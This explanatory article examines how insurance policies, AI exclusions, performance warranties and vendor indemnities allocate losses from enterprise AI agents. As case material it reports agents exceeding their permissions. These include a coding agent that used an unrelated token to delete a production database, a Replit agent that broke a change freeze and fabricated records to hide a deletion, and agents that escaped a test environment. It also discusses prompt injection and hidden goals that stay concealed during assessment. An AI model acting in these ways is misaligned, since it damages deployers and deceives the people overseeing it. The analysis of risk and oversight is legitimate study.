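# Insurance, warranties and certification for enterprise AI agents

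## Who bears the loss when an AI agent fails

Insurance, warranties and certification for AI agents are commercial arrangements that settle who pays when an agent acts wrongly on a company's behalf and give buyers some reason to trust it beforehand. An AI agent here is a system built on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, that takes an instruction in ordinary language, plans the steps and carries them out with little human oversight. An agent can mislead a customer, as a chatbot that only answers questions can, but it can also edit files, place orders and, if it has access to the payment system, send money.

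### From the customer to the model provider

Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe*, which summarises a CNBC report, mentions an AI agent that granted unauthorised refunds to get positive reviews. According to the website Future Humanism, which credits IBM with identifying the case, a customer persuaded the agent to grant an improper refund and then posted a good review. The agent had reportedly learned in training to value such reviews, and it went on to grant more refunds outside company policy. Both accounts are second-hand, so the case serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

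In that story, the deployer (the business that put the agent to work) bore the loss by paying out money it should not have, and its customers lost nothing. When an agent's error goes against a customer, the customer bears the loss first. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a customer who had relied on it took the airline to a tribunal. According to CMSWire, a trade publication, the airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and held the airline liable, which shifted the loss to the deployer.

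Two other companies are involved besides the deployer. The agent vendor builds and sells the agent, and the model provider trains the language model it runs on. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) lists Cursor and Harvey among the vendors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the providers, and JP Morgan Chase and Kaiser Permanente among the deployers. Its account of this market is long and detailed but not disinterested, because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells audits and insurance for agents, and several co-authors work for insurers and brokers.

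A deployer that has paid for an agent's mistake will want to recover the money from the vendor, but whether it can depends more on the contract than on the merits of its claim. According to a February 2026 analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, reported in lawandkoffee's *The Contract You Signed Before Your AI Agent Existed*, vendor disclaimers typically leave the deployer with the loss if an agent wrongly authorises a payment or misprices a product, even if the deployer configured the agent correctly. A National Law Review article on healthcare companies identifies the vendor's own liability insurance as another possible source of recovery, but warns that the contract may cap the amount. A deployer that bought its agent from a vendor may have no contract with the model provider.

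An accident in April 2026 involved every link of this chain. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes it on the website of IBM, which sells AI governance tools. PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, had given a routine task to a Cursor coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it searched an unrelated file for an access token and used the token to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The deletion erased the production database and the backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still restoring service to his customers.

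People disagree about how the law should divide such a loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes two camps. One would make companies liable for any harm their agents cause (strict liability), and the other only for harm that results from failing to take reasonable precautions. The model maker, the cloud provider, the deploying company and the user who gave the instruction may also share responsibility. Srinivasan (2026) thinks the usual picture of developer, deployer and user is already out of date, because companies now combine agents from several providers in one system. Srinivasan proposes that the law require records that let an investigator trace what each agent did.

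### Insurance, promises and certificates

The retailer can act before a court decides who bears the loss. It can pay an insurer to bear part of any loss. It can also negotiate an indemnity, in which the vendor promises to cover specified legal costs and damages, or a performance warranty, in which the vendor promises compensation if the agent falls short of a stated level, such as 99 correct refund decisions in every 100. Or it can ask for a certificate, in which an outside body states that the agent or its maker met a published standard at the time of assessment. A certificate doesn't compensate anyone for a loss, so it is useful only if agents that hold one fail less often, or less badly, than agents that do not.

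Insurance can depend on certification or testing. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, says agents that pass his company's audit could get better insurance terms, just as drivers pay less when their cars have airbags and anti-lock brakes. Kvist was describing the company's plans on its launch day, not reporting actual discounts. Some insurers do the testing themselves. Armilla, which specializes in AI cover, examines a model for vulnerabilities before committing to a policy, according to *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (Newsmax, 2026).

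A vendor can also insure its warranty. A vendor that guarantees a thousand customers that its agent will handle 99 of every 100 refunds correctly may be unable to pay their claims if the agent gets worse for all of them at once. With insurance, the insurer's capital also backs the guarantee. The insurer will want to know how well the agent performs before it agrees, so the same test results may be used to certify the agent, set the premium and support the warranty. This saves effort, but a flaw that one assessment misses can then affect all three.

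### How a policy pays

Insurers distinguish first-party losses, which the policyholder suffers itself, from third-party liability, which it owes to others. The retailer's mistaken refunds and the loss of PocketOS's database are first-party losses. Air Canada's debt to its passenger is third-party liability, and liability insurance typically pays for legal defence as well as damages. One contract can cover both. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* describes one such policy, which the insurer Cowbell announced for small firms in November 2026.

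The premium is the price of the policy, usually for one year. The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything, which gives the policyholder a reason to stay careful. The limit is the most the insurer will pay, typically for all claims in the year combined. A sublimit is a lower limit for one kind of loss.

Suppose the refund agent sends out $400,000 in error over a weekend, under a policy with a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. The insurer owes either the limit or the loss minus the deductible, whichever is smaller. The loss minus the deductible is $350,000, so the insurer pays the $250,000 limit and the retailer bears the remaining $150,000. If the policy had a $100,000 sublimit for mistaken payments, the retailer would bear $300,000. If the insurer believed that such a weekend had a 2 percent chance of happening in any year, it would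 need to charge $5,000 a year for each policy of this kind (2 percent of $250,000) to cover expected claims, before expenses and profit. The hard part of the business is estimating that probability in a way the insurer can defend.

Insurers buy reinsurance, under which another company takes over part of their risk, so that they can write larger policies and survive a bad year. Bad years are a particular worry with AI agents because three model providers account for more than 80 percent of deployments, according to a figure that Trout and colleagues cite. A defect in one model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders in the same week. Insurers call this accumulation risk, and it undermines how insurance normally works, with the many policyholders who have no loss paying for the few who do.

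The firm that sells a policy and assesses the customer may not be the one whose capital is at risk. An insurer can delegate the power to accept customers and set terms to an intermediary called a managing general agent (MGA). Trout and colleagues observe that MGAs are common in new or niche lines where the insurer lacks technical knowledge. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace in which syndicates supply the capital, an MGA is also called a coverholder. Lloyd's *Coverholders* explains that the managing agent that runs a syndicate signs a binding authority agreement, which defines what the coverholder may underwrite, and the coverholder then enters into contracts on the syndicate's behalf. The coverholder acts for the insurers, not the buyer. Whether an MGA also loses money when it misjudges an AI agent depends on how the insurers pay it, so the pay arrangement matters to any argument that relies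 on insurers' self-interest.

### Errors, attacks and hidden goals

An agent can send the same wrong refund for different reasons. The simplest is random error, a mistake that nobody intended and the agent was not aiming for. Language models sometimes state invented facts with confidence, which is known as hallucination. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy this way, and Cursor's support agent invented a rule limiting customers to one device per subscription. Michael von Gablenz, who heads AI insurance at the reinsurer Munich Re, told Newsmax that such errors "cannot be fully avoided in any technical way", because the models are statistical. An insurer can tolerate these errors because it can estimate their rate from a sample. If 1,000 trial refunds, drawn from the same mix as the real requests, contain no mistake, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate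 is below about 0.3 percent.

Losses are harder to predict when people deliberately attack an agent. The customer who talked the agent into an improper refund was exploiting it, and more skilled attackers hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, a technique called prompt injection. Trout and colleagues cite an intrusion at the consultancy McKinsey, where an autonomous agent exploited a flaw in the internal AI platform and within two hours could read and alter its database, including the AI's standing instructions. Tests can measure how well an agent resists known attacks, but not how many people will attack it or what new techniques will be published.

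Harm can also follow from a hidden goal, meaning an objective that a model pursues but that its developer and users did not intend and cannot see in its ordinary behaviour. For example, the refund agent's model might have come to seek good reviews for their own sake, while following company policy whenever a request looks like part of an audit. A thousand trials without an error would then show only how the model behaves in trials, and an insurer could not use them to set an upper limit on its error rate at work.

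The actual refund case is close to this but falls short of it. The agent's training had rewarded it for reviews, and the improper payments would show in the accounts. Trout and colleagues give a starker example, which they class as an alignment failure. A coding agent from the software company Replit had been told to freeze all changes, but it deleted a production database and fabricated about 4,000 records to cover the deletion. The conduct looks deceptive, but it could also have been a clumsy attempt to finish a task, and an investigator cannot tell which from the outcome alone. Their category includes plain misunderstanding as well as adversarial behaviour, so counting alignment failures does not measure how often agents have hidden goals.

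An insurer can pay a claim even if no one has established what caused the loss. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) lists the events that trigger Cowbell's cover, including inaccurate output, adversarial manipulation and an agent exceeding its authorised scope. A loss caused by an agent's hidden goal could qualify as exceeded scope, in which case the insurer would have to pay for a risk it had no way to price.

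### The market as a check on misaligned AI

Kvist told Goldman that top-down regulation is "hard to get right", that AI companies are already walking back their voluntary safety commitments, and that insurance offers a third way to align incentives. A related but more ambitious claim is that business customers will keep misaligned AI (AI that pursues objectives its developers and users do not want) off the market. According to this argument, companies do not want agents that work against them, so they would demand insurance or a certificate. Assessors would reject dangerous agents or charge more for them. Vendors would then fix the agents or lose the sale, and would press model providers for better models.

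This argument is plausible for ordinary unreliability. If an agent gets five refunds in a hundred wrong, testing will reveal the errors and the vendor will hear about them. But the argument depends on assessors being able to see the problem, and a hidden goal is by definition hard to see. If an agent has a hidden goal but behaves well during assessment, it gets the same certificate and premium as an agent without one, and the customer has no reason to prefer the sound agent.

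Trout and colleagues argue that insurers make better judges than ordinary auditors because they bear the financial consequences of their decisions. That gives insurers a motive to look for a hidden goal in an agent, but no method for finding one. The motive is also limited. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by failures of upstream model providers, and a hidden goal would most likely be in the provider's model. They expect private markets to offer virtually no cover for disasters above $50 billion, including loss of control over advanced AI. They also estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents was in "silent" cover, meaning policies that never mention AI and whose price does not reflect it.

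When losses are small and frequent, harms that the tests missed eventually show up in claims, and insurers can respond by raising prices or withdrawing coverage. This helps little when the first visible loss is very large.

### The available evidence

Contracts and published standards show what a party has promised or what an auditor must check, but not whether the insurer pays or the check works. Pricing models spell out how an agent's behaviour translates into money, though they can price only what somebody has observed. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), for instance, derives the loss figures that an insurance contract needs from the agent's observable behaviour, the setting in which it works and the customer's exposure.

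Controlled experiments test for hidden goals most directly, because researchers can plant a goal in a model and see whether testers find it, but a planted goal may not resemble one that arises by accident in training. Recorded incidents involve real losses, but companies have reasons to keep them quiet, and those that become public are often reported second-hand, like the refund case. Surveys measure what executives say they want, which may differ from what they buy, and firms with something to sell pay for many of them.

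Insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire hazards, and Kvist cites it as a model for AI agents. The main weakness of the comparison is that a language model, unlike an electrical appliance, may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

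## What insurance policies cover and exclude

Five parts of the contract determine whether an insurer pays after an agent does damage, and how much. The trigger is the event that must happen before the insurer owes anything. Covered losses are the kinds of loss the contract names, such as legal fees or money sent to the wrong person. The limit is the most the insurer will pay. Exclusions remove particular causes or kinds of loss from coverage. Conditions are the policyholder's duties, such as answering the application truthfully and reporting a loss promptly.

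AI exclusions in liability policies are easier to study than policies written to cover AI. In the United, States, state-licensed insurers generally have to file their liability forms with the state's regulator, where lawyers and journalists can find them. Insurers without a licence in the buyer's state, known as non-admitted insurers, are generally exempt from filing. Bacudo reports that Cowbell will sell its policy for small firms on a non-admitted basis. Public accounts of the new AI policies come mostly from sellers' press releases and interviews, which describe the cover at length and the exclusions briefly or not at all.

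### Cover for a fall in performance

The oldest products insure a measured level of accuracy. Dennis Bertram, head of AI underwriting at the insurer Mosaic, says in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that Munich Re first offered this kind of cover in 2018, without yet using the label AI. Munich Re's product for companies that sell AI is now called aiSure.

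A later product extends the idea to companies that use AI in their own operations. Munich Re's *aiSelf* gives the example of a bank that wants to use its own model instead of human valuers to price houses before it grants mortgages. Munich Re reviews the model, insures it, and pays the bank's losses if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. To claim for an overvalued house, the bank therefore has to show that a human would have avoided the error, and Munich Re does not explain how the two sides would establish that.

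In February 2026 Mosaic and Munich Re announced a joint version of aiSure for AI developers and vendors. *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026) gives the limit as 15 million in euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, while The Royal Gazette gives only the euro figure. The policy pays out when a model misses an accuracy target that the vendor has guaranteed to its customer and the insurer has written into the policy. Bertram's examples are a valuation model guaranteed to come within 10 percent of the sale price, a quality-control system guaranteed to catch 95 percent of defects, and a fraud detector guaranteed to catch 98 percent of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, Mosaic needs past data comparing the model's predictions with actual outcomes. The same kind of data later shows whether the model has missed its target.

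Mixides calls this structure "parametric-like". A parametric policy pays when a measurement passes a set threshold, such as a wind speed in a hurricane policy, without a long damage investigation. The method suits models whose answers somebody can later check against a fact. It would be harder to apply to an agent that reorganises files or negotiates with suppliers, because there may be no sale price or confirmed fraud to compare its work with. Outages, data breaches and negligent deployment remain under the vendor's cyber insurance and its errors and omissions (E&O) insurance, which covers professional mistakes.

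Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025, with the insurer Chaucer leading a group of Lloyd's underwriters. The policy covers a company's legal costs and damages when a customer or another third party sues over an AI failure. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a Financial Times article that Armilla reposted, reports that the policy pays only if the insurer judges that the AI performed below initial expectations, so a mistake alone is not enough. A chatbot that once gave correct information 95 percent of the time and now does so 85 percent of the time could qualify. Armilla said it would have covered Air Canada's loss on the discounted tickets if the chatbot was found to have performed worse than expected.

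Armilla's launch statement (2025) describes a wider trigger than the newspaper does. It includes any failure to perform as intended, as well as critical errors, hallucinations and inaccuracies that lead to damages. The two descriptions could produce different results for the same claim. If a chatbot has always misled one customer in twenty, Armilla would owe nothing for the next one under the newspaper's description, because that error rate is expected. Under the launch statement, the hallucination itself might be enough to trigger a payout. Only the policy wording could settle which description is right.

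A trigger based on an error rate can also miss a few very costly errors. Suppose an insurer covers the refund agent on the understanding that it decides 95 percent of requests correctly. Over 10,000 requests, chance alone would typically move measured accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. If the agent also sent twenty payments of $20,000 to people who were owed nothing, the retailer would lose $400,000, but accuracy would fall only to 94.8 percent. That is within ordinary variation, so a policy that covers underperformance might not pay out.

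### Cover written for agents

Newer policies explicitly cover the agent's actions as well as its accuracy. Armilla has since raised its limit to $25 million per organisation, according to FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M as Traditional Insurers Retreat* (2026), which reads like a company announcement. The expanded policy has a separate category for agent failures, which covers claims arising from incorrect decisions, improper tool use and escalation errors. It also covers property damage, leaks of confidential data and investigations under AI laws such as the EU AI Act. The article calls the policy "all-risks", which ordinarily means the insurer pays for losses from any cause the contract does not exclude. A buyer would therefore learn most about the coverage from the exclusions, which the article does not list.

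In February 2026, the voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced a policy that covers the actions of agents its customers deploy. AIUC arranged the policy, which depends on certification under AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the agents went through more than 5,000 adversarial simulations. The article names no insurer, limit or exclusion, and does not make clear whether a customer with a loss could claim on the policy directly or would first have to claim against ElevenLabs. Its evidence for insurers' confidence is a statement by Kvist, whose company, AIUC, sells the certificate.

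Cowbell's policy comes closest to covering the losses that worry a small business with an agent. It becomes available on 1 January 2027. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) describes its trigger, which Cowbell calls an "AI Incident". An agent can cause one by exceeding its authorised scope, acting without required approval, exposing data, producing inaccurate or unsafe output, or failing to operate within established controls. Manipulation by an attacker, unstable behaviour, model drift (a gradual decline in a model's performance) and algorithmic discrimination also count.

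After an incident, Cowbell may pay to investigate and contain it, preserve evidence, and correct or withdraw faulty output. It may also reimburse money that the business cannot recover after manipulation, an unapproved action or a control failure. Coverage may include two losses specific to AI, which are the usage charges run up by an agent stuck in a loop and those run up by a thief using the company's stolen credentials. The policy may also cover liability claims over discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage, along with some fines where the law allows an insurer to pay them.

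Bacudo gives three of Cowbell's scenarios. In the first, an agent in the accounts department misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments, and a supplier that received some of the money goes into liquidation before returning it. In the second, a quoting agent enters a loop, launches more agents and sends customers wrong prices while the charges mount. In the third, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns at outdated rates, and the clients face penalties and sue the bookkeeping firm. Neither Bacudo nor Insurance Journal gives a limit or any exclusions for the policy.

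Cowbell also sells a cyber policy, Prime One, to companies with annual revenues between $250 million and $1 billion. Cowbell (2026) says the policy has a limit of up to $10 million and expressly covers AI-related incidents, including unauthorised use of or access to a company's AI systems. That example involves people misusing the AI, whereas the new policy for small firms also covers an agent that goes wrong without an intruder.

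Trout and colleagues report that standalone AI policies cover at most $50 million, and they think the largest deployments will need 10 to 100 times that much. They also find the policies expensive and often narrow.

A policy's definitions can narrow its coverage. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, used for its declared purpose. A deployer with such a policy would need to check its coverage whenever the vendor switched to a new model. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the policyholder cannot explain. Read literally, that exclusion would rule out nearly every agent built on a large language model, since even a model's developers cannot fully explain why it produced a particular output.

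### Silent cover in older policies

A company without any of these policies may still have some insurance for its agents, because traditional policies are worded broadly. General liability policies cover "occurrences", meaning accidents, and directors and officers (D&O) policies cover "wrongful acts". According to National Law Review, these terms cover new causes of loss unless the insurer excludes them. Companies first recovered hacking losses this way, under policies written without hacking in mind. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could also cover data breaches that involve AI, and technology E&O policies could cover liability for software failures.

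The same National Law Review article gives a healthcare example. An AI scribe invents a critical note from a consultation, the physician does not notice, and the patient dies after a misdiagnosis. The physician's professional liability policy should pay, because failing to check a note is ordinary malpractice. Coverage is less certain if the false note goes straight into a prescription order and no human makes a mistake. The clinic's general liability policy excludes professional services. Its cyber policy covers security and privacy failures, and whether that includes a hallucination depends on the wording. The other possible source of recovery is the vendor's E&O policy, which presumably does not exclude AI.

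In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, uses the attack to compare the victim's insurance with that of the company operating the agents. A typical cyber policy covers the victim for unauthorised access to its systems, whether the intruder is a person or a program. Insurers have not yet widely added AI exclusions that would remove this cover, and Stewarts expects brokers and policyholders to resist them.

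The operator of an agent is in a weaker position than the party the agent harms. The operator's cyber policy covers harm that its agents do to someone else's systems only if the policy covers "system failure" and the facts fit the definition. Its errors and omissions (E&O) policy may pay, but generally only if the claimant alleges a wrongful act by the operator. An operator whose agent damages a supplier's records could have trouble getting its own insurers to pay, even if the supplier's insurer pays the supplier promptly.

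Some older policies mention AI only to cap what the insurer will pay for it. Preet Gill, a broker at Lockton, which sells Armilla's products, told the Financial Times that a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might carry a $25,000 sublimit for AI-related liabilities. With that sublimit, a company facing a covered AI claim of $400,000 would bear at least $375,000 itself. Trout and colleagues report that insurers often attach sublimits when they add AI cover to an existing cyber policy, so a policy that names AI as covered can still leave the buyer with most of a loss.

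Silent cover helps a policyholder whose claim succeeds, but neither the policyholder nor the insurer can rely on it. Trout and colleagues point out that insurers cannot tell which of their older policies expose them to AI risk, or separate AI losses from others to learn from them. An insurer may discover how large its exposure is only when claims come in.

### Exclusions for AI

Insurers have begun to remove this uncertainty by excluding AI. The most widely available wording comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk that drafts standard policy forms for US insurers. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) prints three new ISO endorsements, which insurers can choose to attach to a general liability policy to change its terms. The endorsements carry a January 2026 edition date.

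All three define generative AI as a machine-learning system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that Verisk based the definition on existing ones from government and the US association of state insurance regulators. The definition easily covers language-model agents. Trout and colleagues observe that it puts a system that only returns text in the same category as one that forms plans and acts on them.

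The ISO forms do not apply to every kind of policy, and some insurers have drafted their own. National Law Review's healthcare article quotes from the Berkley, Philadelphia and Hamilton wordings.

| Exclusion | Policies it applies to | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
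| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations liability | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley "absolute" exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Claims arising out of, or attributable to, anyone's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |
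| Philadelphia Insurance | Technology E&O and cyber | Content that the insured creates for a third party with generative AI while performing services |
| Hamilton Select | Professional liability | Claims that in any way involve the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes defamation and some invasions of privacy, so a chatbot that falsely accuses a customer of theft could cause a loss that CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 excludes. The three ISO forms matter less for an agent that pays out money by mistake. Even without them, a general liability policy would not have reimbursed the retailer's refunds, because it covers injury to others. Standard versions also do not treat electronic data as tangible property, so they usually do not cover a deleted database.

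Much of the breadth of these exclusions comes from the phrase "arising out of". An insurer does not necessarily have to show that AI was the only cause of a loss, according to a National Law Review article on the end of silent cover. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, similarly says that CG 40 47 may apply when AI is one of several contributing factors. An exclusion for claims "for" a particular kind of harm would generally require a closer connection.

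Berkley's wording goes further because it applies to the use of AI by anyone. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion also applies to a policyholder's failure to notice that a third party's content came from AI, and to the policyholder's own policies and procedures on AI. If shareholders sue a board for supervising an agent badly, the board's D&O policy could exclude the claim, even if the agent belonged to a supplier. Broad wording is also a risk for the insurer. National Law Review's healthcare article notes that if a definition is wide enough to include predictive text, policyholders can argue that the exclusion is ambiguous, and courts read ambiguous terms against the insurer that wrote them.

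By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to a review of state filings cited by Bloomberg Law. A national insurer may file the same wording in dozens of states, so probably far fewer than 2,369 insurers are involved. Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' AI exclusion forms. Approval lets an insurer use a form but does not show how many policies contain it.

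Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. He argues that exclusions help keep insurers in the market, because an underwriter who cannot exclude an unfamiliar risk may refuse the customer. Alana McMullin, a lawyer at Lathrop GPM who works on insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption in most lines of insurance, but she says insurers may hesitate because a policy that excludes something as common as AI is harder to sell. Some may prefer to charge extra and keep covering the risk. Von Gablenz of Munich Re, which sells AI cover, predicts that companies will pay to restore the cover that the exclusions remove.

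Trout and colleagues recommend excluding upstream model failures, among which they count hallucinations, outages and systemic defects in the underlying model. Their recommendation does not show that current policies contain such an exclusion. Insurance Journal reported at the launch of Armilla's policy, however, that it covers hallucinations, and Cowbell's trigger includes inaccurate output. Adding the exclusion to either policy would remove much of the coverage the buyer expected.

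The exclusion would also be difficult to apply. Trout and colleagues concede that an investigator often cannot tell a hallucination by the model from a configuration error by the deployer unless the company has kept good technical logs. Without them, the two sides would disagree about the cause of the loss after the claim instead of when they signed the contract.

### How the wordings treat a hidden goal

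Most of these triggers depend on what the agent did, and none of the published descriptions includes a requirement that the policyholder prove why the agent did it. A policy that covers a harm is therefore not evidence that anyone has assessed its cause.

The sellers' descriptions of their assessments support this distinction. According to Bacudo, Cowbell considers how well a business can observe its AI tools, how much authority the tools have, and what controls govern their use, alongside its other underwriting information. Armilla's chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, told the Financial Times that his company assesses a model and gets comfortable with the probability that it will degrade. The ElevenLabs simulations drew on known failures such as hallucination and prompt injection. Each of these checks can help predict losses. For example, a business with spending caps and human approval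 for large payments will lose less to a bad agent, whatever the agent is pursuing. But the checks concern the agent's surroundings or its visible performance, so an agent with a hidden goal could score well on all of them.

Coverage for such an agent under a performance policy could depend on when the harm began. If the agent behaved well during the assessment and badly afterwards, its measured accuracy would fall, as in Armilla's example of a drop from 95 to 85 percent, and the insurer might pay. If it had been doing the same harm all along without anyone noticing, the harm would already be part of its expected performance, and the insurer could argue that its performance had not worsened.

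Cowbell's wider trigger raises a question about what "authorised scope" means. Suppose the retailer allows its agent to grant refunds of up to $500, and the agent secretly favours customers who are likely to leave good reviews. Each refund is within the agent's permissions, but the pattern breaks company policy. The agent has exceeded its scope if scope means the purpose for which the retailer deployed it, but not if scope means the actions the software allows. Other parts of the trigger, such as failure to operate within established controls, might still apply, depending on how the full policy defines them.

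The retailer must also discover the problem in time. Many liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year, and policies for a company's own losses often require the company to discover the loss within a set period. A company will notice at once if an agent deletes a database, but it may not notice a small bias in thousands of payments until after it has changed insurers.

The cause of a loss matters again when an insurer relies on an exclusion. Usually the policyholder has to show that the loss fits the trigger, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. If a policy excluded defects in the upstream model, the insurer would have to trace the retailer's loss to the model's training. Because hidden goals are hard to detect, the insurer would be unlikely to be able to prove that one caused the loss, which would help the retailer. A black-box exclusion avoids this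 problem because the insurer needs to show only that the policyholder could not explain the system.

The cause of a loss can also determine how much the insurer owes. Insurance contracts typically contain aggregation clauses, which define when several losses count as one. Trout and colleagues recall the multibillion-dollar dispute over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. Suppose the refund agent sends 200 improper payments of $2,000 each under the earlier example's policy, which has a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. If the payments count as one loss of $400,000, the insurer owes the full $250,000. If the deductible applies to each payment separately, every payment falls below it and the insurer owes nothing. The retailer would want to argue that one hidden goal caused all 200 payments, but might be unable to prove it. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies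 should state in advance which shared causes, such as similar hallucinations from one bad dataset, make separate losses count as one.

### Whose intent counts

Liability insurance does not normally pay for harm that the policyholder meant to cause. The standard ISO general liability policy excludes bodily injury and property damage that the insured expected or intended, judged from the insured's standpoint. Many E&O and D&O policies also exclude the insured's deliberate fraud or crime. An agent with a hidden goal could appear to act on purpose, so an insurer might cite such an exclusion to deny the deployer coverage.

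The words "the insured" make that argument weak. The insured is the company and, in some circumstances, its managers and employees. A software agent is not a person, and the company did not share an aim it did not know about. An insurer could answer that the agent acts for the company, as Air Canada's chatbot did. But a company can be responsible for conduct it did not want, and the tribunal in that case held the airline liable without finding that it had intended to mislead the customer.

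An injury should count as an accident, and therefore an "occurrence", if the company did not intend or expect it, even if the company chose the activity that led to it. National Law Review describes another argument that insurers may make, which is that there was no occurrence because the company deployed the AI on purpose. But a company also sends out its delivery vans on purpose, and its insurer still treats a crash as an accident.

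The insurer has a stronger argument based on what the deployer knew. Bloomberg Law reports that Anthropic's stock-market listing documents disclose that models have circumvented network restrictions and granted themselves permissions. A deployer that has read such a warning knows that misconduct is possible, but that is far from expecting a particular injury, and companies routinely insure against things they know might happen. The deployer's position would be much worse if its staff had seen the refund agent making improper payments and left it running.

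E&O policies generally require an alleged wrongful act by the deployer, according to Stewarts, so a claim may fall outside the policy if the deployer did nothing identifiably wrong. The less the deployer could have known about an agent's hidden goal, the harder it is for claimants to identify such an act. They will probably allege poor supervision or excessive permissions, which would bring the claim within the policy. If they cannot, and the law does not impose strict liability, the deployer may owe them nothing, and they would have to seek compensation from someone else.

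Crime insurance has a similar gap. It covers theft by employees, but policies typically define an employee as a natural person. An AI agent that secretly diverts refunds, as a dishonest employee might, does not fit that definition.

In July 2026 McMullin told Insurance Journal that no leading case showed how courts would interpret the new AI exclusions, and she expected early disputes over D&O and E&O policies. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* attributes part of the uncertainty to older policies, which were written on the assumption that people make the decisions.

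Having to answer application questions truthfully could discourage companies from looking for hidden goals in their agents. National Law Review's healthcare article warns that if a company describes its AI use inaccurately, the insurer may have grounds for rescission, which means cancelling the policy as if it had never existed. If an insurer asks about known defects, a deployer whose tests have found signs of a hidden goal must report them and may pay more or lose its cover, while one that has never run such tests can truthfully say it knows of no problem. An insurer could remove this advantage by requiring every applicant to run the same tests, if tests that can find a hidden goal exist.

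## What vendors promise in indemnities and performance warranties

A deployer can also try to recover a loss from the company that sold it the agent or model. The large model providers' standard contracts offer broad protection against copyright claims but very little against an agent's mistakes. Some smaller AI vendors guarantee a measured level of performance and pay the customer if they miss it.

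### Copyright indemnities

A model trained on copyrighted material may reproduce part of it, and the owner may sue the company that used the output. According to Mondaq's *OpenAI's Copyright Shield Broadens User IP Indemnities for AI-Created Content*, the first vendors to promise protection sold tools with narrow uses, such as Shutterstock's image generator. On 7 September 2023, Microsoft made a similar promise to paying customers of its general-purpose Copilot assistants. Google and OpenAI did the same. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* reports that Anthropic followed near the end of the year.

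Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic defends customers against third-party claims that their paid use of Claude, or the resulting output, violates intellectual property rights. Anthropic also pays any judgment against the customer and any settlement it has approved. The indemnity also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. Google Cloud says its indemnity likewise has two parts, one for training data and one for output.

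In its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI promises protection against claims over output to companies that build software on its models through the API and to organisations on the ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare plans. The clause does not mention the ChatGPT Business plan.

All these promises have conditions. Microsoft adds the ones in the table to those already in the customer's licensing agreement.

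| What removes the protection | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer knew, or should have known, that the use was likely to infringe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer disabled filters or other safety features | Yes | Not listed separately | Yes |
| The customer modified the output | Yes | If the claim arises from the change | If the customer should have known the change was likely to infringe |
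| The customer combined the output with another company's technology | Yes | If the claim arises from the combination | Not listed |
| The customer had no right to use the input | Yes | If the claim arises from the input | Yes |
| The claim concerns a trademark used in trade | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The exclusion for combined technology matters most for agents, because an agent combines a model with other software by design. The retailer's refund agent reads orders from one system and sends payments through another. OpenAI's wording, read literally, removes the protection even if the other software had nothing to do with the infringement. Under Anthropic's narrower wording, the protection should still apply if the agent copied a paragraph from a copyrighted guide into an email, because the claim would not arise from the payment system.

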